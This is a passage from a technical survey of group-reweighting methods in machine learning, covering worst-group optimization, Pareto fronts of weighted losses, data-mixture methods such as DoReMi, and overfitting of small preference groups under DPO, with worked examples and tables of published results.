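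A worst-group solution is Pareto-efficient if it is unique, a condition that the survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) includes when it states this result. Tanji and colleagues state that convex group losses are enough to make every worst-group solution Pareto-efficient, but the noisy-label example is a counterexample. One group's loss is fixed at 0.50 and the other's is $\theta^2$. Both are convex, and any $\theta$ with $\theta^2 \le 0.50$ solves the worst-group problem, but only $\theta = 0$ is efficient. Strictly convex losses guarantee a unique solution, but the loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters.

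There are several ways to choose among tied solutions. Martinez and colleagues search only the Pareto front, so that no group suffers what they call unnecessary harm. The blend of average and worst-group loss that Ramesh and colleagues proposed has a similar effect if it gives every group a positive fixed weight. A model that did better for some group and no worse for any other would then have a lower average loss and no higher worst-group loss, so an exact minimum of the blend is always on the front.

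Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, minimize the highest group error, then the second highest among the solutions that remain, and so on. They show that this rule can be very sensitive to small estimation errors. In their example, one classifier has error rates of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three groups, and another has rates of 0.5 plus a tiny amount, 0 and 0.5. The exact rule picks the first classifier. If someone slightly overestimates the lowest achievable worst-group error, the rule can pick between the two at random, which raises the third group's error from 0 to about 0.25. Diana and colleagues therefore use a definition that tolerates approximation. Group losses estimated from a few dozen preference pairs have much larger errors than the one in this example.

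### Points on the front that no weighted sum reaches

The theorem does not work in reverse. Every exact optimum with positive weights is on the front, but some points on the front may not minimize any weighted sum. Suppose only three models are available, with these losses for groups A and B:

| Model | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Favours A | 0 | 1 |
| Favours B | 1 | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.6 |

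None of the three models dominates another. For any weights, the balanced model's weighted loss is 0.6, while the better of the other two has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less. Minimizing the weighted loss with fixed weights therefore never selects the balanced model, even though it has the lowest worst-group loss.

This cannot happen if the losses are convex, because every point on the front then minimizes some weighted sum of the losses with non-negative weights. Martinez and colleagues argue that neural networks come close to meeting this condition in terms of their outputs, since a large enough network can represent the average of any two others. Smaller networks may not be able to.

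*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a simple network with two linear layers, one that all tasks share and one with a separate output for each task. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its own best loss, and the front is a single point. With fewer units, the tasks compete, and the achievable results form several curved surfaces. Where two of these surfaces meet, the front can have a valley that weighted sums miss, as they miss the balanced model above.

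Hu and colleagues show that when the shared layer has one unit, weighted sums can reach the whole front exactly when the vectors of each task's best predictions can be made free of negative correlations by reversing the signs of some of them. These reversals are allowed because each task's output layer can undo them. But ten tasks have 45 pairs and only nine independent reversals, so the condition rarely holds for unrelated tasks. If the vectors are drawn at random from a symmetric distribution, the probability that it holds shrinks exponentially with the square of the number of tasks.

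They then tested a network with one shared unit on three torque-prediction tasks from a robotics dataset, using 100,000 random sets of weights. The solutions clustered near the corners and along some edges of the front, where one or two tasks do well at the expense of the rest. Two versions of MGDA, an algorithm that combines the tasks' gradients at each step, found balanced solutions in the middle that none of the weighted sums had reached.

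These results suggest that worst-group training could reach a compromise that no fixed weights would produce. That compromise would still trade one group against another relative to an exact pooled solution, because both are on the Pareto front. The proofs cover only linear networks in which all tasks share the same inputs and the shared layer has either one unit or one fewer than the number of tasks. Each task also had its own output layer, whereas a preference-trained language model usually has a single output for all groups.

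Hu and colleagues show that randomization removes the gap. A system that flips a coin between the first two models in the table has an expected loss of 0.5 for each group, which is lower than the balanced model's loss for both. This is consistent with the theorem because the coin flip adds new options to the class.

### The translation experiments of Xin and colleagues

Real networks are not convex, and nobody trains them to an exact optimum, so whether they behave as the theorem predicts is an empirical question. In 2022, Xin and colleagues ran the main test, which examined whether specialized multi-task optimizers, which adjust task weights or gradients during training, could beat a weighted sum with fixed weights. The five optimizers they tested on translation did not include group DRO, and none of the tasks used preference data. But robust reweighting also adjusts weights during training,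 and languages compete for one model much as groups of annotators do.

Xin and colleagues trained models to translate from English into two languages at a time. They set the weights by sampling, so a language with a ratio of 30% supplied 30% of the examples in an average batch. The ratio for French ran from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points, and they tried six learning rates at each ratio, which made 54 models for every front. They kept the base model small, at 120 million parameters, to increase competition between the languages and give the specialized optimizers the best chance.

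French always had about 41 million training examples. The other language had much less data in some experiments than in others.

| Language paired with French | Training examples | Pattern in training loss | Pattern in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 26.0 million | Trade-off | Trade-off |
| German | 4.5 million | Trade-off | Trade-off |
| Romanian | 0.6 million | Trade-off | One ratio best for both |

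With Chinese and German, all the specialized optimizers produced results on the same trade-off front as fixed weights. In most runs, their weights hardly changed during training, so the optimizers behaved much like fixed weighting. These results match the theorem's prediction, even though the networks met its conditions only approximately.

In the Romanian experiment, training loss again showed a clear Pareto front, but test loss did not. A mix of about 30% Romanian and 70% French gave the best test results for both languages. The specialized optimizers settled on nearly equal weights and did significantly worse on test data. Changing from equal weights to 30/70 therefore improved test loss for both languages, even though it traded one language's training loss against the other's.

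This gain came from giving the smaller language less weight than equal weighting would. Romanian made up only 1.5% of the combined data, so 30% was still about twenty times its natural share. The lowest ratio tested was 10%, so the experiment does not show how ordinary pooled training would have compared. Repetition is a likely reason for the poor results at high ratios. With batches of 1,024 examples and about 400,000 steps, a full run at 30% goes through the Romanian data around 200 times and the French data about seven times. Xin and colleagues attribute the test results mainly to how strongly training limits overfitting on the smaller language (regularization).

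Xin and colleagues doubled, tripled and quadrupled the number of layers, which raised the parameter count from 120 million to 187 million. Each larger model had a strictly better trade-off front between French and Chinese than the base model. With fixed weights, the largest also trained slightly faster than the base model did with MGDA, at 5.5 steps per second against 4.8, because MGDA computes a separate gradient for each task. Training a larger model with fixed weights was therefore a better use of computing time than running MGDA on the base model.

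The experiments also show how easily a poorly tuned baseline can create a false gain. Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. Xin and colleagues simulated nine such searches with different starting values and took the best result from each. The standard deviation of these results was six to seven times that across random seeds at a fixed learning rate. Repeating a run with several seeds, as Ramesh and colleagues did in the five-country experiment, does not capture this source of error.

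Published results on CelebA, a set of 200,000 face images with 40 attributes to predict, vary in the same way. Four earlier papers reported average errors between 8.71% and 9.99% for plain weighted sums, and five reported between 8.25% and 10.82% for MGDA. When Xin and colleagues tuned both methods carefully, the test errors were 9.23% for weighted sums and 9.53% for MGDA. On CityScapes, a set of street scenes with two tasks, models trained with fixed weights formed the Pareto front on test data, and the specialized optimizers did clearly worse. One task's loss was about ten times as large as the other's, and most of the best models were trained with less than 20% of the weight on that task, so equal weights are not neutral when losses differ in scale.

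In all these experiments, the "front" consists of the best models that researchers trained. Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning* that nobody can compare a network with every possible setting of its parameters. A method on the observed front could still be far from the true one.

### Later confirmation and dissent

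In *On the Pareto Front of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023) confirmed the contrast between large and small datasets with more than 200 translation models. When both languages had millions of examples, putting more weight on one always improved it and worsened the other. After they cut the Chinese data from 10 million examples to 260,000, test performance on Chinese peaked at a sampling ratio of about 20%. Beyond that, extra weight on Chinese harmed both languages. The larger language kept improving as its own share rose, which suggests that a trade-off remains below the peak.

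On image tasks, too, the shared gains appear in test results. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, compared joint training under fixed weights with separate models for each dataset. Joint training generally did not do better on the training data, even where it did better on test data. The best weights were rarely equal.

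Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, defend specialized optimizers, but mainly in comparison with equal weights. They tested harder problems than earlier critics had, including a version of CityScapes with three tasks and a chemistry dataset with eleven. They also trained on each problem with fixed weights copied from late in a specialized optimizer's run. The table shows average test performance relative to a separate model for each task, so higher is better.

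| Problem | Equal weights | Well-chosen fixed weights | Best specialized optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping digits | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Street scenes, three tasks | −5.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Molecular properties | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Fixed weights recovered most or nearly all of the advantage, as Xin and colleagues would predict, but they were less reliable. On the molecular data, one set of weights gave results ranging from about −50% to −95% across runs. Gama and Grassi also needed a specialized optimizer to find the weights. *AutoScale* (2025), which proposes a way to find good weights within a single run, describes the amount of computation this search takes as the main open problem for weighted-sum training.

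The clearest exception to the 2022 results comes from Choi and colleagues, several of whom also worked on those results. They trained a model on French alone for 400,000 steps, then on a mix of French and Romanian for another 50,000. On test data, this gave better Romanian translation than any fixed ratio had, without losing all of the performance on French, and the results went beyond the trade-off front for fixed ratios. The same schedule brought no improvement for French and Chinese, which both have plenty of data. Even in the Romanian experiment, the advantage didn't extend to training loss, where the schedule did noticeably worse than fixed ratios.

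## Gains when training stopped before the data was learned

Developers rarely train a language model until its loss stops falling. A model is underfitted if more steps or better optimization could still lower its training loss. The theorem in the previous section rules out Pareto gains only over an exact optimum, so it may still be possible to improve on an underfitted model for every group.

The room for improvement left by stopping early does not explain why the majority would gain when it loses weight to a minority. The majority can gain if both groups need the model to learn the same thing and the model learns it faster from the minority's data. Suppose most annotators choose mainly by clarity and slightly by accuracy, while a minority chooses by accuracy alone. The model learns about clarity quickly from the majority's pairs, but about accuracy only slowly. It learns about accuracy quickly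 from the minority's pairs, which benefits the majority too.

### A two-parameter example

Let $u$ and $v$ measure how far the model is from having learned about clarity and facts. The losses of the majority A and the minority B are

$$L_A = \tfrac12\,(u^2 + 0.01\,v^2), \qquad L_B = \tfrac12\, v^2$$

Both parameters start at 1, and both groups' losses are minimized when both are 0, so the groups' preferences are fully compatible. With weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ and a step size of 1, each gradient step multiplies $u$ by $1 - w_A$ and $v$ by $1 - w_B - 0.01\,w_A$. Pooled training with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore multiplies $u$ by 0.1 per step and $v$ by 0.891, so $v$ shrinks much more slowly. Equal weights multiply $u$ by 0.5 and $v$ by 0.495.

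| Steps | A's loss, pooled | A's loss, equal weights | B's loss, pooled | B's loss, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.0032 | 0.0316 | 0.315 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.00199 | 0.00197 | 0.199 | 0.0018 |
| 5 | 0.00158 | 0.00049 | 0.158 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.00050 | under 0.000001 | 0.050 | under 0.000001 |
| 20 | 0.00005 | under 0.000001 | 0.005 | under 0.000001 |

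After two steps, equal weights trade A against B, cutting B's loss to about a tenth of its pooled level but raising A's to ten times its pooled level. After five steps, they are a Pareto gain, with A's loss less than a third of its pooled level.

The reversal happens because pooled training soon has little left to learn from A's data. By the second step, $u$ has fallen to 0.01, and 98% of A's remaining loss comes from $v$. At that point, weight on B's data lowers A's loss about 39 times as fast as the same weight on A's own data. B's data can lower A's loss only if the two groups' gradients point in at least slightly similar directions, a condition examined in "What gradient conflict does and does not predict".

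After five steps, equal weights also do better on the objective that pooled training minimizes. This objective, the average loss with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, is 0.0005 under equal weights and 0.0172 under pooled training. By the argument behind the theorem, any Pareto gain in training loss also lowers the pooled loss, so a developer can check that first. If the reweighted model has a lower pooled training loss than the pooled model, pooled training had not reached its optimum.

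Training for more steps removes the difference. Pooled training needs 11 steps to match the loss that equal weights reach on A in five steps, and 31 steps to match their five-step loss on B. In the limit, both weightings bring both losses to zero.

Better optimization also reduces the difference. With the best constant step size, about 1.55, pooled training reduces A's loss to 0.00083 after five steps, roughly half its value with a step size of 1. Adam, a standard optimizer that rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, would remove the difference entirely in this example, because changing the weights only rescales the gradients of $u$ and $v$. In a real network, what the model learns slowly is spread over many parameters, so Adam cannot correct for it as fully. Even so, a better learning rate might have produced some of the gains reported for reweighting.

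### DoReMi and its gain on 22 kinds of text

The best-known claim of a gain for every group comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) applied group DRO to The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text from 22 sources such as web pages, Wikipedia, computer code and medical papers, and treated each source, or domain, as a group.

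The method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the original mixture of domains.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO, but use excess loss instead of loss to update the domain weights.
3. Average the domain weights over the proxy's training run, and train a large model in the ordinary way on text sampled in those proportions.

A domain's excess loss is the average over its tokens (words or pieces of words) of

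$$\max\{\ell_{\text{proxy}} - \ell_{\text{ref}},\; 0\}$$

where the two terms are the proxy's and the reference model's losses on the token. It estimates how much the proxy still has to learn. Text that no model can predict well has a high loss under both models, so its excess loss is small and it does not attract weight. This addresses the problem of noisy groups described earlier.

Xie and colleagues used reference and proxy models with 280 million parameters to choose the training mixture for a model with 8 billion. The large model had lower perplexity than the baseline on all 22 domains, even though the method had lowered the weight of 13 of them, some drastically. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and the average of this loss over the domains fell from 1.64 to 1.40. Scientific papers from arXiv went from 10.5% of the mixture to 0.4%, yet their loss fell from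 1.64 to 1.38. General web text rose from 11% of the mixture to 61%.

The gain was less uniform when the proxy and the main model were the same size.

| Size of all models | Domains improved | Average loss, baseline | Average loss, DoReMi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 22 of 22 | 2.32 | 2.13 |
| 510 million | 15 of 22 | 2.08 | 2.06 |
| 760 million | 17 of 22 | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| 1 billion | 19 of 22 | 1.87 | 1.83 |

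On average, 18 of the 22 domains improved, so three of the four mixtures left some domains no better off or worse off.

Underfitting could explain part of the gain. The 8-billion-parameter model saw about 105 billion tokens, or 13 per parameter, and it reached the baseline's final accuracy on question-answering and similar tasks in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The 280-million-parameter model saw the same number of tokens, about 375 per parameter, so it should have had the least left to learn. But its loss fell by 0.19, far more than in the three sizes above it. Both models with large gains trained on the mixture chosen by the 280-million-parameter proxy, so the mixture may matter more than how far training had progressed.

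Two other results from the same experiments bear directly on robust reweighting of preference data. When Xie and colleagues replaced excess loss with ordinary loss, as GR-DPO does, the resulting mixture improved none of the 22 domains, and the worst domain's loss rose from 2.39 to 2.66. The second result concerns the proxy models, which group DRO trained directly with weights that changed during the run. The smallest proxy beat the baseline on 19 domains, but the other three did not beat it on any. At those three sizes, the gains came from training a new model on a fixed mixture, and robust training by itself made the model worse.

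The published losses for the 8-billion-parameter baseline are oddly similar across domains. They all lie between 1.58 and 1.71, although the domains include mathematics exercises, film subtitles and novels, and some kinds of text are usually much easier to predict than others. In the *Aioli* experiments described below, for example, the perplexity of books appears to be several times that of scientific papers. Xie and colleagues do not explain the similarity, so the size of the gain in any one domain is hard to interpret.

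### Why domains with less weight might still improve

Xie and colleagues suggest an explanation based on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A model needs few examples to learn very predictable text. Very unpredictable text is close to random, so it leaves little to learn, because an untrained model already gives all tokens about the same probability. Reweighting can therefore reduce the weight on both kinds of text without making the model much worse at predicting them. It shifts that weight to domains in between, and what the model learns there may also help with the rest.

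They illustrate this with an example that has three domains and a vocabulary of three tokens. The model estimates each domain's token probabilities separately. It starts from a guess of one third for each token, and this guess counts as much as one observed token. With $n$ training tokens from a domain, the expected squared error of the estimate is

$$\frac{nH + \Delta}{(n+1)^2}$$

$H$ measures how random the domain is, and $\Delta$ measures how far the initial guess is from the truth. When Xie and colleagues ran DoReMi on this example with 500 training tokens in total, it gave the three domains weights of 0.39, 0.61 and 0. The formula gives the following errors, in thousandths.

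| True token probabilities | Error with equal weights | Error with DoReMi's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.73 | 1.50 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3.95 | 0 |

The error is lower for every domain. The third domain does best with no data, because the initial guess is exactly right and a random sample can only move the estimate away from it. The other two domains gain from the extra data.

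A similar case arises in preference training. Before the first DPO step, the implied probability of either choice is 50%, which is correct for a group whose labels are random, with either choice equally likely. Removing that group's pairs would not hurt that group and would leave more of the training budget for the others. Ordinary group DRO would instead raise the group's weight, as it does for other noisy groups.

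The example is less convincing as an account of The Pile. The models in these experiments had a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so treating every token as equally likely would give a loss of about 12.5. The baseline's loss was below 2 in every domain, so its predictions were not close to random in any of them. The explanation could still be right about very predictable text. Domains could also still help one another, but the example does not test this because its model learns each domain separately. The gain in the example comes from a shortage of data rather than of training steps, and it shrinks toward zero as the number of tokens grows.

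### Comparisons with simpler mixtures

Xie and colleagues' baseline multiplied each domain's size by the number of times The Pile's creators had chosen to repeat it, so it was not pooled training. If those choices were poor, many other mixtures could beat them. Four proxies of different sizes did lead to mixtures that improved the 8-billion-parameter model on all 22 domains, even though general web text made up 61% of one mixture and 12% of another.

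Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) added the missing comparison with pooled training in *Adaptive Data Optimization*. They weighted each domain of The Pile by its number of tokens and noted that very few earlier studies had tried this. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on seven benchmarks of common-sense reasoning and similar skills.

| Domain weights | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
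|---|---|---|
| Original Pile weights | 45.4 | not reported |
| DoReMi | 45.5 | 57.5 |
| Equal | 45.7 | 55.7 |
| Number of tokens | 46.3 | 58.5 |
| Adaptive Data Optimization | 47.0 | 59.0 |

DoReMi's weights were barely better than the original ones at the smaller size and did worse than pooled training at both. Since the weights depend on the tokenizer, Jiang and colleagues used a set that another team had computed for the same one. They also found pooled training difficult to beat on The Pile's validation loss, where their method did slightly worse. The differences in accuracy are small, but they suggest that much of DoReMi's original advantage came from a weak baseline.

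Their own method is closer to what the underfitting mechanism calls for. During training, it fits a curve $\varepsilon + \beta n^{-\alpha}$ to each domain's loss after $n$ examples. The expected fall in loss from one more example is then

$$\frac{\alpha\,(L-\varepsilon)}{n}$$

where $L$ is the current loss and $\varepsilon$ the estimated minimum. A domain therefore gets more weight if its loss is both far from the minimum and falling quickly. The method also takes into account the domain's size and its recent share of the training data. A noisy group that has already reached its minimum would get almost no weight, however high its loss.

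*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared several mixing methods with equal weights, using models with 160 million parameters trained on six combinations of text sources from SlimPajama, another pretraining dataset. DoReMi had lower average perplexity than equal weights on three of the six. It was much worse on two others, by 5.3 points where equal weights gave a perplexity of 36.0 and by 6.9 points where they gave 41.6. No existing method beat equal weights on all six combinations, and even a search over ten full training runs beat them on only four.

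Chen and colleagues trace these failures to assumptions about how groups affect one another. DoReMi's update amounts to assuming that training on a group lowers only that group's loss, so it would miss the benefit in the two-parameter example, where training on B lowers A's loss. *Aioli* instead trains briefly on each group in turn, measures how every group's loss changes, and adjusts the weights accordingly. It beat equal weights on all six combinations, but by only 0.27 points on average.

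*DoGE* (Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2023) does take such benefits into account. It gives a domain more weight if that domain's gradient has a large inner product with the sum of all the domains' gradients. In the two-parameter example, this rule would start with almost equal weights and strongly favour B after two steps of pooled training. A model with 684 million parameters had lower perplexity with DoGE than with either equal weights or DoReMi on five of SlimPajama's seven domains. But in the *Aioli* experiments, DoGE beat equal weights on only one of the six combinations.

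The best weights also depend on how long training lasts, as they do for A in the two-parameter example. When Fan and colleagues trained DoReMi's small models for 50,000 steps instead of 10,000, the resulting weights changed by an average of 0.08 per domain, more than half the average weight of 0.14. Chen and colleagues tested weights learned on shortened runs in a full run. With all seven sources, DoGE's perplexity rose from 27.4 to 32.3 and DoReMi's from 27.1 to 28.8, while equal weights gave 26.4.

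Changing the weights during training avoids choosing one compromise for the whole run. In the two-parameter example, giving A all the weight in the first step and B all the weight in the second brings both losses to zero. *RegMix-D* (2026) changes the mixture several times during training. On The Pile, with a 1-billion-parameter model, it outperformed DoReMi and an earlier fixed-mixture method across 13 benchmarks. All 26 settings tested beat the fixed mixture.

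The more recent *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) has better average results for DoReMi. It reports a validation perplexity on SlimPajama of 3.30 for DoReMi and 3.31 for DoGE, compared with 4.13 for equal weights. But it describes both methods' gains as unstable, with worse results on rare kinds of text, so the lower average would be a trade-off rather than a Pareto gain. Most of these comparisons report only averages, so we can't tell from them whether every domain gained. But the advantage over simple mixtures is small and inconsistent, which would be surprising if reweighting reliably produced Pareto gains.

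### Reweighting reasoning problems by difficulty

In 2026, two teams applied the same idea to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In the standard method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training reinforces those that score above the average for that problem. "Group" here means the set of answers to one problem, not a subset of the data. If the answers are all right or all wrong, none scores above average, and the problem provides no training signal.

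In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) sorted about 14,000 mathematics problems into ten groups by how often the model got at least one of eight answers right. Problems moved between groups as the model improved, and group DRO set the weight of each group. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of the six benchmarks.

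| Model and method | MATH 500 | AMC | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, standard | 50.6 | 34.7 | 23.1 |
| 1.7 billion, reweighted | 63.2 | 39.4 | 25.1 |
| 4 billion, standard | 72.1 | 60.9 | 30.5 |
| 4 billion, reweighted | 75.8 | 64.1 | 41.0 |
| 8 billion, standard | 73.5 | 66.6 | 36.9 |
| 8 billion, reweighted | 76.2 | 70.9 | 42.4 |

Scores rose on all six benchmarks at all three sizes. The easiest benchmark, MATH 500, also improved, so there is no sign that gains on hard problems lowered accuracy on easy ones. However, Panaganti and colleagues do not compare the final models on the easy and hard groups used in training. That comparison would be difficult because each model's groups depend on its own success rate. In a separate test on the MATH benchmark with fixed groups, the worst group's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

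The comparison has two weaknesses. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, which favours runs whose results fluctuate more. The group weights also do not average to 1, so multiplying the reward signal by them changes its strength relative to the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

The gain also probably did not come from favouring the worst-served groups. Much of the weight went to problems on which the model already succeeded 60% to 90% of the time, given eight attempts. The model can learn from these problems quickly, so this pattern fits the underfitting explanation better than the worst-group one. A second method kept the weights unchanged but gave some groups more attempts per problem, with the same average number of attempts. It increased the share of problems solved within eight attempts by a relative 10% or so, nearly as much as reweighting did. Both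 methods may simply have made better use of a limited training budget.

Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Task GRPO* that the standard loss is a poor guide to difficulty, because it has the same value when the model gets every answer right as when it gets every answer wrong. Panaganti and colleagues compute their weights from this loss. Ramesh and colleagues instead use each task's accuracy-based reward and its rate of improvement, balanced by a constant λ. A large λ favours the task with the lowest reward.

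In the first experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on three tasks: arithmetic puzzles, logic puzzles and finding the rule behind a pattern. Compared with the strongest baseline, reweighting raised accuracy on the worst task by at least six points and also raised the average. It reached 50% accuracy on the worst task in half as many steps. The baselines kept training heavily on the arithmetic puzzles, which the model already solved well, and gained little.

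When each task had easy, medium and hard versions, small values of λ lowered accuracy on the easy tasks relative to the strongest baseline and raised it on the hard ones. At the largest value, accuracy on the worst task was six points higher than the baseline's, but the average was lower than at small values. When Ramesh and colleagues used rewards alone, almost all the weight went to whichever task was worst at the time, and the arithmetic puzzles played almost no part in training after the early steps. Faster learning on hard tasks can therefore raise the average in one set of tasks and reduce accuracy on easy tasks in another, even with the same method and model.

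### Training the baseline for longer

If a gain comes from underfitting, it should shrink when the baseline trains for longer. One can test this by training the pooled baseline until its training loss levels off, then comparing its loss on each group with the reweighted model's. Xie and colleagues trained both models for the same 200,000 steps, so their experiment does not show whether the baseline would have caught up on all 22 domains with more training.

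Extending both runs only briefly can mislead, because the gain may grow before it shrinks. In the two-parameter example, A's gain from equal weights rises from 0.00002 after four steps to 0.0011 after six, then begins to shrink. The ratio between the two losses is also misleading, because it grows from about 3 after five steps to about 1,000 after ten, while the difference between them falls by more than half.

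The longer baseline also needs its own learning rate and schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, and Jiang and colleagues observe that loss tends to fall faster as the rate drops. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is therefore at a disadvantage compared with the final checkpoint of a short run. In the five-country preference experiment, GR-IPO used a higher learning rate than IPO, so a fair test would train IPO for longer and also at that higher rate.

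The prediction is less clear for new data, because a longer run may also use more examples. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) identifies conditions in regression problems under which mixing data sources makes the error fall faster as the dataset grows. Under those conditions, adding data would not remove the relative advantage of a better mixture. Repeating the test on a fixed set of preference pairs avoids this complication.

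A gain that disappears with longer training may still be useful because it saves computation. In the example, the pooled run needs six times as many steps to serve B equally well. A developer who can run the extra steps does not need the new weights. If the groups' training losses converge and the reweighted model still does better on unseen pairs, underfitting cannot be the reason.

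## Gains on unseen data from shared structure and less overfitting

A model can fit its training pairs almost perfectly and still make many errors on new ones. The theorem on weighted sums covers only the loss that training minimizes. Every group can therefore gain on unseen pairs even when lowering one group's training loss raises another's, as Xin and colleagues found for Romanian and French. Whether this happens depends on what the groups have in common and how badly the model overfits each one.

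### The two parts of held-out error

Let $\theta^*_w$ be the model that exact training with group weights $w$ would find with unlimited data, and $\hat\theta_w$ the model it finds with the data available. If $L_g$ is the expected loss on unseen pairs from group $g$, then

$$L_g(\hat\theta_w) = L_g(\theta^*_w) + \big[L_g(\hat\theta_w) - L_g(\theta^*_w)\big]$$

The first term contains label noise and whatever the model class cannot fit for all groups at once. The theorem applies to this term, so new weights cannot reduce it for every group. The second term, in brackets, is the error from limited data, and new weights can reduce it for every group. If the first term rises for a group, that group gains overall only if its second term falls by more.

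In a simple example, a model has to estimate a quantity from two groups' ratings. The groups agree on the quantity, and its true value is 0. Group A supplies 900 careless ratings with a noise variance of 9, and group B supplies 100 careful ones with a variance of 1. Each group's average is typically off by about 0.1. The table shows squared error for a sample in which A's average is 0.1 and B's is −0.1, excluding the part that no single estimate could remove.

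| Weights of A and B | Estimate | A, training | B, training | Either group, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (pooled) | 0.08 | 0.0004 | 0.0324 | 0.0064 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0 |

Compared with pooled training, equal weights raise group A's training error and lower group B's, but both groups have lower error on unseen ratings. Over many samples, the average error on unseen ratings is 0.0082 with pooled training and 0.0050 with equal weights.

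The gain comes from the reliability of B's ratings, not from B's small size. If all ratings were equally noisy, no other weighting would give either group a lower expected error than pooled training. By the Gauss–Markov theorem, the same is true of any linear model that describes both groups correctly. The majority can therefore gain only if the minority's data contains something that pooled training underuses. The minority's labels may be cleaner, or its data may clearly show a feature that regularization keeps the pooled model from learning.

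Because A's ratings are noisier, group DRO would give A all the weight in this example, and the average error would rise to 0.01 for both groups.

### The cost to a large group

Even when the majority does not gain, it may lose very little. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model a group's held-out error as

$$\sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

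where $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group and $n$ the total number. The first term covers what the model can learn only from the group itself, the second what it can learn from anyone, and $\delta_g$ is the error that remains with unlimited data.

In one example, a linear model has two groups that share $d$ coefficients but have separate intercepts. With $n_g$ examples from group $g$ and $n$ in total, the group's error from limited data is roughly $1/n_g + d/n$ times the noise variance. With 20 shared coefficients and 1,000 examples split 900 to 100, this multiple is 0.021 for the large group and 0.030 for the small one. An even split gives 0.022 for both, which raises the large group's error by 4% and lowers the small group's by 27%.

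Because returns diminish, even a developer who cares only about the average should over-represent small groups. If two groups are equally hard to learn and $p = 1$, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply 25% of the data. But the large group never gains from this shift, because the shared term depends only on the total amount of data.

The formula describes collecting different data, whereas reweighting reuses the same examples. For the shared part of the model, with equal noise, weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ give the same precision as an unweighted sample of size

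$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{w_A^2/n_A + w_B^2/n_B}$$

For groups of 900 and 100 pairs, the effective sample size is 1,000 under pooled training, 360 under equal group weights, and 163 under the group DRO weights of 0.22 and 0.78 from the earlier example. If both groups had a hundred times as many pairs, the effective sample size under equal group weights would be 36,000, and the lost precision would hardly matter.

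Rolf and colleagues varied the groups' shares in five datasets while keeping the total size fixed. Average loss changed little over a wide middle range of shares, but individual groups' losses changed considerably. On two image tasks, group DRO reduced group losses more than sampling by group did, and it also lowered the average loss when one group was badly under-represented. Weighting had little effect on two of the other datasets and raised the loss on the third, a set of book reviews. The benefit of either method was largest when one group had a very small share.

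Groups also varied in how much their data helped one another. In images of skin lesions, data from older patients appeared to help with younger patients, but not the reverse. These estimates are uncertain because quite different parameters fit the same results.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found similar formulas unstable and looked for a more direct predictor. They fine-tuned image and text classifiers on mixtures in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had never trained on images from that source.

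The distance between groups in the pretrained model's internal representation predicted whether more data from a group would help. The group's scarcity in the original data and its low initial accuracy did not reliably predict this. The accuracy result is a problem for group DRO, which gives high-loss groups more weight on the assumption that they need it. Alloula and colleagues also prove that, when only the last layer is trainable, changing the mixture can barely change either group's accuracy if the groups' representations nearly coincide. Reweighting groups that share almost all their features therefore does little harm, but it is also largely unnecessary.

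### How models memorize small groups

Giving a small group extra weight makes the model train on the same few examples more often. Suppose training draws 3,000 pairs from group A's 900 and group B's 100. Pooled training uses each pair three times on average. With equal weights on the two groups, training uses each of B's pairs an average of 15 times and each of A's fewer than twice. With a weight of 0.78 on B, the average for B's pairs rises to about 23.

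DPO rewards ever larger margins on these repeated pairs. If people in group B make the more common choice 80% of the time, the lowest achievable loss on new pairs is 0.50. A model that memorizes each recorded choice with 99% confidence has a training loss of only 0.01. If it is just as confident in the more common choice on new pairs, its held-out loss is

$$-0.8\ln 0.99 - 0.2\ln 0.01 = 0.93$$

This loss is higher than the 0.693 before preference training. Ranking accuracy would still be 80%, so it would not show the damage. IPO's finite target margin and the label penalty used by Jian and Yang discourage this overconfidence.

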